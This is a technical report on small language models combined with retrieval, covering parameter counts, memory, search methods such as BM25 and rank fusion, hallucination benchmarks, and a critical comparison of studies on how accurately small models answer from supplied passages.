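# Small Language Models with Retrieval: What They Can Do, Where They Fail and What They Cost

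## What a small language model with retrieval is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one piece at a time. The best-known models run in data centres, on many processors. A small language model is light enough for a phone, a laptop or a single cheap server. It writes fluently, but it holds far fewer facts than large models and gets many questions wrong when it relies only on its training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. A search program finds passages relevant to the question in a collection of documents, such as a factory's manuals or a hospital's guidelines, and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this separates the store of knowledge from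 the model, so the owner can update the system by changing the documents without changing the model.

People who choose a small model over a large one usually give one of four reasons. Questions and documents can stay on the user's machine, the system works without a network connection, answers come quickly, and there is no per-token fee. Liquid AI, which builds small models, advertises them for all four reasons. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of small models that extract relationships from text, adds a fifth, which is control over the exact model version in use.

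### Parameters, tokens and memory

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Model size is usually measured by how many there are, so "4B" in a model's name means about four billion parameters. The count also largely determines how much memory the model needs. Makers mostly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so 8 billion of them take up 16 GB. Quantization rounds each parameter to a coarser number with fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same 8 billion take up 4 GB, plus some overhead. For Gemma 4 E4B, a model of about this size, Google lists 17.9 GB at 16 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits. The rounding can reduce quality. To limit the loss, Google also offers versions trained with simulated rounding so that they learn to compensate for it.

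Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, on average a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to hold the instructions, the passages, the question and the answer. Google's small Gemma 4 models have a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for a fair-sized book. A whole manual may therefore fit in the prompt without a search, but every added token uses more memory, on top of what the parameters need, and lengthens the wait for the first word of the answer. Some small models also lose much of their accuracy when the prompt fills most of the window.

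### Where "small" ends

Small language models have no agreed size limit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) calls a model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and runs fast enough to serve one person. In 2025, that included most models under 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), which is about building a model into a phone app, puts the typical limit at 3 billion. The use of "tiny" also varies. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites work on "tiny" models of 30 to 120 million parameters and other work on "tiny" models of 1 to 1.5 billion. In this report, "small" means up to about 10 billion total parameters, and "tiny" means under 1 billion.

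A parameter count defines a small model better than the device it runs on, because phones can now run large models too. For a while the two definitions gave similar results. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) estimates a model's memory use by multiplying its total number of parameters by the bytes each one takes, then adding 25%. An entry-level Android phone with 4 GB of memory can spare about half of it, which by this rule holds at most 3.2 billion parameters at 4 bits. But in July 2026 PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presented a 27-billion-parameter model at roughly one bit per parameter. It takes 3.9 GB, less than Gemma 4 E4B at 4 bits, and fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. *Millie 2* (2026) runs a 177-billion-parameter model on phones. Its main file is 56.3 GB, so the phone holds only part of the model at any moment and fetches the rest as needed.

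Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide part of their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. Such a model has a total parameter count and a much lower active count. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active. Both counts are too high for a small language model, and at 4 bits its parameters alone would fill about 300 GB. "Small" in its name is only relative to its maker's other models.

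Its sibling, Inkling 2 Mini, is harder to classify as small. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active, takes up about 20 GB and runs on a laptop. It passes each token through its middle layers three times, which raises the computation per token to that of 5.4 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) lists 5.4 billion as the active count, so specifications can give the model's size as 26.4, 5.4 or 3.4 billion parameters.

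Memory and knowledge are both reasons to define a small model by its total parameter count. Google's 26-billion-parameter mixture activates 4 billion parameters per token, but needs all 26 billion in memory to run at full speed. *Millie 2* weakens the memory argument, since clever fetching can get round that requirement. Knowledge matters more here. Thinking Machines found that the extra passes through the middle layers improve reasoning but add no facts, because knowledge depends mostly on the total count. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) also found that recall of facts followed total parameters across 28 models. Inkling 2 Mini therefore falls outside the definition, although it computes like a small model. Gemma 4 E4B qualifies, with 4.5 billion "effective" parameters, which its name refers to, and 8 billion by Google's count once large lookup tables are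 included.

The table lists small models current in late 2026. The figures come from Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) and Google, except Olmicro's memory, which is calculated using the 25% rule.

| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Context window (tokens) | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 billion | 256,000 | about 1 GB |
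| Olmicro (five sizes) | Ai2 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 64,000 | 0.2 to 1.7 GB |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B | Alibaba | 0.8 and 2 billion | 262,000 | under 2 GB |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Alibaba | 4.7 billion | 262,000 | about 3 GB |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Alibaba | 9.7 billion | 262,000 | about 6 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Google | 8 billion | 128,000 | 4.5 GB |

Three of the five Olmicro models are tiny, at 275, 450 and 810 million parameters. All five are base models, which continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. They would need that training before they could serve in a question-answering system.

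### From question to answer

Suppose a technician at a pump has its manual on a laptop and types, "What torque do the cover bolts on valve DV-14 need?" The pump and manual are fictional, but similar question-answering systems exist. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) presents MATE, which answers questions about tactical doctrine and stores every component locally.

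**Splitting.** Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the manual into passages, often of a few hundred words each. If the passages are too short, "tighten its bolts to 45 N·m" can end up in one and the name of the valve in another. Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap by a sentence or two to make this less likely. If the passages are too long, each one mixes several subjects and only a few fit into the prompt. Splitting works poorly for diagrams and tables. Ha and colleagues instead retrieve whole pages and give them to a model that reads both images and text.

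**Indexing.** The program then builds one or two indexes over the passages. A keyword index lists the passages in which each word occurs. A vector index stores an embedding of each passage, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A separate small model computes the embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index should also record each passage's source. MATE, for example, keeps a file that links every segment to its source document.

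**Keyword search.** Now the technician's question arrives. The standard method for matching its words against the passages is BM25, which adds up a score for every question word *w* that a passage contains:

score = sum over *w* of IDF(*w*) × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg))

IDF(*w*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Here *N* is the number of passages in the collection, *n* is the number that contain the word, and *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage being scored. *L* is the length of that passage and *L*avg is the average length. The settings *k* and *b* are typically 1.2 and 0.75. IDF gives rare words more weight. In a manual of 2,000 passages, "torque" gets a weight of 1.6 if it occurs in 400 of them, and "DV-14" gets 6.1 if it occurs in only four. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average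 length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1 and three multiply it by 1.57, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. A single mention of "DV-14" therefore adds more to the score than any number of mentions of "torque". This is what the technician needs, provided the index keeps part numbers whole instead of splitting them at the hyphen.

**Search by embeddings.** Keyword search can miss a passage that words things differently from the question. A question may ask for a torque, while the passage with the answer reads "Refit the cover of valve DV-14 and tighten its bolts to 45 N·m" and never uses the word "torque". Embedding search covers such cases. The same small model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the program looks for the passages whose lists point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers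 in the two lists, divided by the lengths of both lists as vectors. "What torque" and "tighten to 45 N·m" get similar lists. But most embedding models also give similar lists to DV-14 and DV-41, which are different valves.

**Merging and reranking.** Since the two methods fail in different ways, many systems run both and merge the lists. Their scores are on different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the ranks. A passage gets 1 / (60 + rank) points from each list, and the points are added. If the right passage comes second in both lists, it gets 1/62 twice, or 0.0323. A parts list that mentions DV-14 three times comes first by keywords but thirtieth by embeddings, and gets 0.0275. The bolt instructions for DV-41 come first by embeddings and twentieth by keywords, and get 0.0289. The right passage therefore ranks first in the merged list, although neither search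 ranked it first.

A reranker can then reorder the best few dozen candidates by comparing each one with the question in more detail, which would take too long for the whole manual. Rerankers can also be small. LFM2-ColBERT-350M, which Liquid AI offers for both retrieval and reranking, has 350 million parameters.

**Building the prompt.** The program then assembles the model's input from an instruction (for instance, to answer only from the passages and to decline if they lack the answer), the top passages with their page numbers, and the question. MATE, which searches by embeddings alone, takes the five most similar segments in order of similarity and caps their total length at 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Five segments fit under that cap only if they average 800 characters or fewer.

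**Generating the answer.** Finally the language model processes the prompt and writes its answer token by token, ideally "45 N·m" with the page number.

The system can fail when it searches for passages or when it reads them. The standard measure of the search is the hit rate, the share of questions for which the passages include the answer. Ha and colleagues report a similar measure, a recall of 93.37% within the top five pages, on synthetic questions about procedures, diagrams, safety notes and specifications. Recall equals the hit rate if each question has one correct page. Real technicians abbreviate, misspell and leave out the model number, so a system's hit rate in the hangar may well be lower.

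### Why a small model needs the passages

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 1.7 billion parameters can therefore hold at most 0.4 to 0.9 GB, and common facts fill that space first. Below a certain size, the main problem is that the model never stored the facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes these missing facts from facts that a model stored but fails to recall. As models grow from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts never stored falls from 85% to 23%. The largest models store nearly all the facts, and their main limit is recall.

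Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against library catalogues. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Llama got 30% of its references fully right at 8 billion parameters and 72% at 405 billion.

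Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the 16 models that are not mixtures. It relates the quality of recall to the logarithm of the parameter count, with a coefficient of 1.48, and to the logarithm of the number of published works on the topic, with a coefficient of 0.46. By these coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves recall about as much as having some 1,600 times more literature on the topic. That ratio is only a rough estimate, because the curve explains 60% of the variation and they tested only scholarly references. The direction is clear enough, though, and a small model is unlikely to have learned facts as rare as the torque settings of one particular pump. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for very rare facts.

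The current small models show the same shortage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which a model answers difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering without any documents or tools. The model is told to answer only if it is confident. A second language model, the judge, then compares each answer with the reference and rates it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, "25" is partially correct, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses not rated correct, which also include partially correct answers and questions not attempted.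 Non-hallucination is 100% minus that rate.

Liquid AI tested six small models on the public questions of this benchmark for the LFM3 release in October 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two scores.

| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 7.1% | 92.9% | 7 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 8.8% | 53.7% | 42 |
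| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 billion | 9.1% | 84.4% | 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 9.8% | 72.1% | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 billion | 15.7% | 13.6% | 73 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 billion | 13.2% | 52.6% | 41 |

All six models answer fewer than one question in six correctly. The questions are hard for any model, and the most accurate models of November 2025 got 39% right. The six differ far more in how often they guess than in accuracy. The highest accuracy is about twice the lowest, while the model with the most wrong answers gives eleven times as many as the model with the fewest. LFM3-1.7B declines most questions and is right about half the time when it does answer. Qwen3.5 4B answers nearly everything and is wrong more than four times out of five. Some of its lead in accuracy may come from guessing, since a model that always answers will get some questions right by luck that a more cautious model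 would decline.

The guessing figures vary with the test set-up. Artificial Analysis tested the two Qwen models in March 2026 and found hallucination rates of 80% for the 4B and 82% for the 9B, while Liquid AI got 86% and 47%. Accuracy changed little, at 12.8% and 14.7% in one run and 15.7% and 13.2% in the other. The finding that small models know little is therefore solid, but a ranking of them by caution is much less reliable.

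In the model card for its earlier *LFM2 1.2B*, Liquid AI recommends the model for RAG and data extraction and advises against using it for knowledge-intensive tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, LFM3-1.7B scores 7.2% without tools and 13.9% with them, an improvement Liquid AI credits to search. But Qwen3.5 4B drops from 12.8% to 11.6% with tools, so a model can have access to outside text without benefiting from it.

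### The accuracy of the whole system

Scoring a RAG system with a single number requires a way to mark its answers. The oldest is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals the reference after light clean-up, such as lowercasing and removing punctuation and articles. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. If the reference is "45 N·m", both "45 newton metres" and "Tighten them to 45 N·m" fail. Exact match especially lowers the scores of small models, because they often depart from the requested format. *Less Is More* describes small models that add formatting marks around their output or translate labels they should have left alone.

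A judge model of the kind that AA-Omniscience uses can accept a correct answer in different words, but it sometimes makes mistakes. Judges seem to be good at yes-or-no verdicts and less reliable on the degrees in between. When Smith and colleagues had a model judge whether references were on topic, it agreed with human raters 96.3% of the time on yes or no, but only weakly on when to say "partly". A third option is to measure how similar the answer is in meaning to the reference. Ha and colleagues report 87.20% on such a measure, but that figure is not an accuracy, because a wrong answer can still score high. For example, "tighten to 45 N·m" and "tighten to 54 N·m" are very similar sentences, but the higher torque could strip the bolts.

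With a marking method in place, the accuracy of the whole system splits into two cases, depending on whether the search found the passage:

accuracy = hit rate × accuracy with the passage + (1 − hit rate) × accuracy without it

As an illustration, suppose the search finds the right passage for 80% of questions (the hit rate). The small model answers 75% of those correctly (its reading accuracy), and 5% of the rest from what it learned in training. The system's accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.61. With the same search, a larger model with a reading accuracy of 90% would raise this to 0.73. Keeping the small model and raising the hit rate to 95% would raise it to about 0.715, and matching the larger model would take a hit rate of about 97%. At these numbers, each additional point of reading accuracy adds 0.8 points to the system's accuracy and each additional point of hit rate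 adds 0.7, so which one to work on depends mostly on which is easier to raise.

This comparison slightly favors the small model because it assumes both models answer 5% of questions correctly when the passage is missing, although a large model stores more facts. If the large model answered 30% of those questions correctly, its system would reach an accuracy of 0.78. The small model's system would reach only 0.75, its reading accuracy, even with a perfect search.

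The formula is exact when all three numbers come from the same questions and the same set-up. People often combine figures from separate tests, which gives only an estimate. For example, the accuracy without the passage is not quite the same as the closed-book accuracy in the table above, because after a failed search the prompt still contains wrong passages that can mislead the model. The terms also affect each other. Sending the model ten passages instead of five raises the hit rate, but it also adds irrelevant text, which may lower the model's accuracy with the passage.

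## Answering from the right passage

The worked example above assumed a reading accuracy of 75% for the small model. Three studies from 2026 measured similar quantities and got widely different results. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reported that a 7-billion-parameter model extracted the answer from a supplied passage for only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer alone. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) reported 95.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches et al., 2026) rated a 4-billion-parameter model almost level with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI.

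The passages the researchers supplied and their criteria for a correct answer explain this. The choice of models cannot explain it, because all three studies include the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024.

### Three tests, three results

Pandey tested each model on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each model answered first without passages, then with passages from an ordinary search, and then with an "oracle" passage, chosen because it contains the answer. The oracle passage rules out search failures, so any remaining errors should be reading errors. Pandey scored the answers by exact match.

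Pandey then sorted the questions separately for each model, counting those the model had answered correctly without passages as known and the rest as unknown. By definition, a model without passages scores 100% on its known questions and 0% on its unknown ones. The table gives the scores with passages.

| Model | Unknown questions, ordinary search | Unknown questions, oracle | Known questions, ordinary search | Known questions, oracle |
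|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.2% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |

Even with the oracle passage, the 7B model wrongly answered 42% of the questions it had got right without passages. The 360M model got only 11 questions right without passages, so its figures for known questions mean little. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, took a smaller test without the oracle and also did worse with passages, scoring 16.5% to 17.5% with them and 24.0% without. Pandey concluded that models of this size mainly fail at using passages, so better search would help them little. Pandey recommends using larger models, retrieving only for questions the model probably cannot answer, or training small models specifically to work from passages.

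Or's test used 3,000 questions, 1,000 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. It compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The models could write at most five tokens, too few for any reasoning.

| Model | Success without a passage | Success with the oracle passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.9% | 91.8% |
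| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 90.1% |

The smallest model came first with the passage, and the commercial model came last. Or also calculated how much the passage reduces a model's uncertainty about the correct answer. If the correct answer has *k* tokens and the model gives them the probabilities *p*1 to *pk*, its uncertainty is

*S* = −(ln *p*1 + … + ln *pk*) / *k*

and the Normalized Context Utilization (NCU) is the share of this uncertainty that the passage removes:

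NCU = (*S* without passage − *S* with passage) / *S* without passage

NCU is the fraction by which the passage reduces *S*, the negative natural log of the typical token probability, with negative values set to 0. If the passage raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.9, *S* falls from 3.0 to 0.105 and the NCU is 0.96. The three Qwen models scored 0.864, 0.864 and 0.868 in order of size, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.777. But NCU can be low for models that already know the answer. A model that goes from a probability of 0.9 to 0.95 is right both times and gets an NCU of only 0.51. GPT-4o-mini had the highest score without passages, so its low NCU may partly reflect what it already knew.

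Baturova and colleagues tested 17 models that run on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory. They used 500 Russian questions, 100 from each of five sources. Some were yes-or-no questions, some were about Wikipedia articles, and some were questions that the team wrote about conference presentations for its own product. Every model received the reference documents, and three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness and for faithfulness, which is how well the documents support the answer.

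| Model | Correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini without documents | 0.47 | not scored |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Vikhr Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Meno-tiny 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |

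The best small models score within 0.02 of GPT-5-mini on correctness but 0.06 to 0.09 below it on faithfulness. The models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.41 to 0.46 with the documents, no better than GPT-5-mini did without them.

### Gains, losses and the net effect

Pandey's most striking claim is that adding passages can make a small model worse overall. Passages help with questions the model cannot answer and can spoil answers it already had, so the change in accuracy is

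net effect = share unknown × gain on unknown questions − share known × loss on known questions

Pandey puts the share of questions the 7B model already knows at 18.5%. The net effect of ordinary search is therefore 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 percentage points. With the oracle, the net effect is 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = +4.2 points.

These results are approximate because the gains and losses come from the 756 questions for which Pandey found an oracle passage, while the 18.5% appears to be a share of all 1,000. Pandey's percentages are consistent with the total of 2,588 wrong answers with the oracle if the 7B model knew the answers to 166 of the 756 questions, or 22%. With that share, the net effect is −5.0 points for ordinary search and +2.2 points for the oracle. The signs stay the same, but the oracle's benefit is half as large.

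The formula equals zero, meaning passages neither help nor harm, when the known share is the gain divided by the sum of gain and loss. For the 7B model this is 8.0 / (8.0 + 51.2), or 13.5%, with ordinary search and 26% with the oracle. If the model knows less than that, passages help even at Pandey's low success rates. The technician's question about valve DV-14 is an extreme case, because no model knows the answer and so passages can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The negative result concerns general-knowledge questions, for which a small model needs retrieval less.

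The large losses on known questions are also partly due to how Pandey chose them. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly once. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, depending on small details of the prompt. In one run it gets about 50 right, and these become its known questions. With a slightly different prompt, it would get about 25 of those 50 right, along with about 25 of the other 50. It would appear to lose 50% of its known questions although its accuracy had not changed. A control run with a reworded prompt and no passages would show how much of the 42% comes from this effect.

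The same effect inflates the gains on unknown questions. The two errors cancel in the net effect, which is accuracy with passages minus accuracy without them, so overall accuracy is the safer figure to compare with other studies. On the 756 questions with an oracle passage, overall accuracy comes to 13.8% for the 1.5B model, 19.7% for the 3B model and 24.2% for the 7B model. These scores are still very low for questions whose answers are supposedly in the prompt.

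### What the models had to read

Pandey searched 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2% of English Wikipedia. The oracle for a question was a passage from this collection that contained the text of the reference answer, but such a passage might not answer the question. For "Who wrote the music for Phantom of the Opera?", the reference answer is Andrew Lloyd Webber. A passage about his musical *Cats* could contain his name without mentioning *Phantom*. The 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context who wrote the music. Pandey counted this as a refusal to use an available answer, but if the passage was about something else, the reply was right.

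Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may contain only incidental mentions of the answer. There are probably many of these, because Pandey drew whole articles by title, which gave the article that answers a given question roughly a 2% chance of being in the collection. Yet 75.6% of the questions had an oracle passage, so nearly all of these passages must come from other articles. Some will state the same fact, since Wikipedia repeats facts across articles, but most passages that mention "Denmark" or "1889" are unrelated to a particular question with that answer.

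The search results fit this explanation. Embedding search returned a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 38.2% of the Natural Questions items and 30.6% of the HotpotQA items. So for more than half of the questions with an oracle passage, no passage containing the answer was in the top 20. If the oracle passages really answered the questions, a good embedding model would probably have found more of them.

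Pandey repeated the analysis without the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages, and no model's result changed by more than one point. This is reassuring only if incidental mentions are rare, because if they make up most of the oracle passages, removing 15% leaves most of them in.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used the same two question collections, exact-match rule and 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B, and added Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. It offers a better test because its passages were those that the collections themselves mark as evidence, one for each Natural Questions item and two for each HotpotQA item. Setiawan repeated them to fill five slots, so the prompt contained no irrelevant passages. The three models answered about 92% of the questions, and 56.9% of those answers matched the reference exactly.

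On the 532 questions that Setiawan also used in a test with misleading passages, the models' exact-match scores were between 53.3% and 72.8%. Without any passages, the models got 12.0% of them right. These questions are easier than the rest, and the required output format put the answer in its own field, which avoids some of the wordy replies that exact match rejects. Even so, 53.3% is more than twice the 24.2% that Pandey's 7B model scored. The wrong passages probably account for most of that difference.

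Pandey's results with ordinary search need the same caution. The top five passages contained the answer string for only about a quarter of the questions, so the models were mostly reading irrelevant text. Such text does seem to lower accuracy, since the 3B model scored 19.5% with no passages but 12.5% with them, even when told to use them only if they helped. But these results come from a poor search, so they are weak evidence of how well small models read the right passage.

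### What counted as a correct answer

Exact-match scoring lowers Pandey's scores further. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3B model answered that construction took place between 1887 and 1889. This counted as wrong because the reference answer was "1889". Pandey estimates that accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%, which would still leave most of the failures. Pandey classified 61% of the 7B model's failures as having no meaningful connection to the passage and 24% as refusals. Both kinds of failure would be expected if many of the passages were irrelevant.

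Or's rule errs in the opposite direction. It ignores what the model writes and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer. If this mean exceeds 0.05, the answer counts as a success. Or chose the threshold because a random token would have a probability of about 0.00001, but an answer can be far more likely than chance and still not be the one the model would give. Suppose the model gives "Andrew" a probability of 0.01 as the first token, then "Lloyd" 0.9 and "Webber" 0.95. The mean is the cube root of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.20. This is four times the threshold, yet the model would almost certainly begin with some other name.

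The scores without passages show how lenient the rule is. Without passages, Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 53.6% in Or's test, while Pandey found that the same model answered 9.0% of questions correctly by exact match. TriviaQA, which may be easier than the other collections, supplies only a third of Or's questions, so it cannot account for a gap this wide. Under Or's rule, the 7B model also scores slightly below the 1.5B model, although larger models normally store more facts.

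Or's 95.9% therefore shows that the passage made the correct answer plausible to the 1.5B model, not that the model would have written it 95.9% of the time. The ranking by size is no more reliable. A model that tends to write "1889 (opened in March)" instead of "1889", or to start with a full sentence, can give the reference answer a low probability even when it would answer correctly, and larger models may do this more often. The models also ran at different precisions, since Or quantized the 72B model and ran the smaller ones at 16 bits.

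Baturova and colleagues used other models to judge the answers. Their reference answers average about 42 tokens, which is too long for exact match to be useful. They chose the judges by testing whether models could tell correct answers from mismatched ones, made by pairing a question with an answer from another dataset. The three they picked scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on F1, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. But the test was easy, because an answer about a different subject is much easier to reject than one that gets a single number wrong.

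Two of the three judges, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 8B, were also among the models tested, so each helped to mark its own answers. Qwen3 8B also belongs to the same family as the 4B model that did so well. Models may favour answers in their own style, and a small preference would be enough to create or hide a gap of 0.02. A gap that small could also be due to chance in a 500-question test. If individual scores vary by about 0.4 around the average, each average is uncertain by nearly 0.02. Judges can award any value between 0 and 1, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

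The larger differences in that study are more reliable. The gap between 0.71 for Qwen3 4B and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 1.5B is too wide to be chance, and self-preference is unlikely to explain it because both are Qwen models. The study gave every model the same prompt, which did not tell them to answer in Russian, and some switched to English. The weaker models may therefore have scored lower partly because of their Russian or the prompt.

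### What size is enough

Two tests from 2025 avoid most of these problems. One of them, *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4.1 to write 2,350 questions about news articles from a single day in March 2025, then gave each model the article behind the question. The news was too recent for most of the models to have learned it in training, and without the article they answered between 3% and 18% correctly. The answers were short phrases copied from the article, so a judge model only had to check whether the first line of the reply was the same phrase. This leaves much less room for opinion than a score for overall correctness. To check the method, four people each read articles and answered 25 multiple-choice questions, and all 100 answers matched the reference.

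For the other test, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,650 items from Natural Questions, each with the paragraph marked as its evidence. A reply counted as correct if its first token appeared anywhere in the reference answer. This is lenient, since "July" would pass for "15 July", but unlike Or's rule it depends on what the model writes.

All of these studies except Setiawan's give separate scores for several sizes of Qwen2.5, so readers can see the effect of the method on identical models. The figures for Pandey are the overall accuracies calculated above.

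| Study and measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey, exact match, answer string in passage | – | 13.8% | 19.7% | 24.2% | – | – |
| Baturova and colleagues, average judge score | – | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Hagström and colleagues, first token | – | 70.1% | – | 76.2% | 81.4% | – |
| Li and colleagues, short answers | 70.9% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
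| Li and colleagues, multiple choice | 55.2% | 90.6% | 94.5% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| Or, probability above 0.05 | – | 95.9% | – | 92.3% | – | 91.8% |

The same 7B model scores anywhere from 24% to 95% depending on the test, so its parameter count tells a buyer little about its accuracy. A single published score is also hard to interpret without knowing the passages and the marking rule. Comparing sizes within one test is more useful. Larger models do better in every row except Or's, and most of the improvement comes from the first increases in size.

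Accuracy improves most steeply around 1 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues gave models a news article and asked short-answer questions about it, models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters scored 70% to 75% and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 85.5%. On multiple choice, the smaller models scored 55% to 59% and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 90.6%. Li and colleagues infer that the smallest models lack the capacity to understand the article and pick out the answer. Their results suggest that this is only part of the reason, because the smallest models did better when writing the answer than when choosing it from four options, even though guessing alone would earn 25% on multiple choice. Some of the models' multiple-choice errors probably come from difficulty handling the options.

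Accuracy on the news questions rises little with model size above about 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 3B got 86.9% of the short answers right, the 72B model 90.9% and GPT-4o 91.8%. Differences of a few points are not meaningful here, since the 14B model scored 84.7%, lower than the 1.5B model. Accuracy rises more with size in the test by Hagström and colleagues, where GPT-4.1 reached 84.2%, eight points above the 7B model and 14 above the 1.5B model. That test uses Natural Questions, which are Google searches by people who had not seen the answer, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote the news questions with the article in view. Questions that borrow a passage's wording are easier to answer from it. Real users' questions are more like the Google searches, so the news test probably overstates how well small models would do in practice.

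Training a model to follow instructions also matters, sometimes more than its size. Hagström and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with and without this training. The 1.5B model scored 70.1% with it and 44.0% without it, a far larger difference than the one between the 1.5B and 32B models. At 7B, the training added less than five points.

Newer models also answer better from a passage than older ones of the same size. In the Russian test, Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.58 for correctness, compared with 0.54 for the older Qwen2.5 3B and 0.32 for Llama 2 7B, from 2023. None of the six studies tested the small models of late 2026, such as LFM3-1.7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E4B. If the trend has continued, the size needed today is probably somewhat smaller than these results suggest.

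The evidence supports using an instruction-tuned model of about 3 to 4 billion parameters to extract a single fact that a short passage states outright. Such a model scores within about five points of much larger ones on news articles, though the gap is probably nearer ten on questions that people ask in their own words. A good model of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters can do the job if a few more errors are acceptable. This conclusion is fairly secure for short English texts from news sites and Wikipedia. It is less certain for technical manuals, where the fact may be in a table or depend on a condition two paragraphs earlier, and for other languages, where the only evidence here is the Russian test with its imperfect judges.

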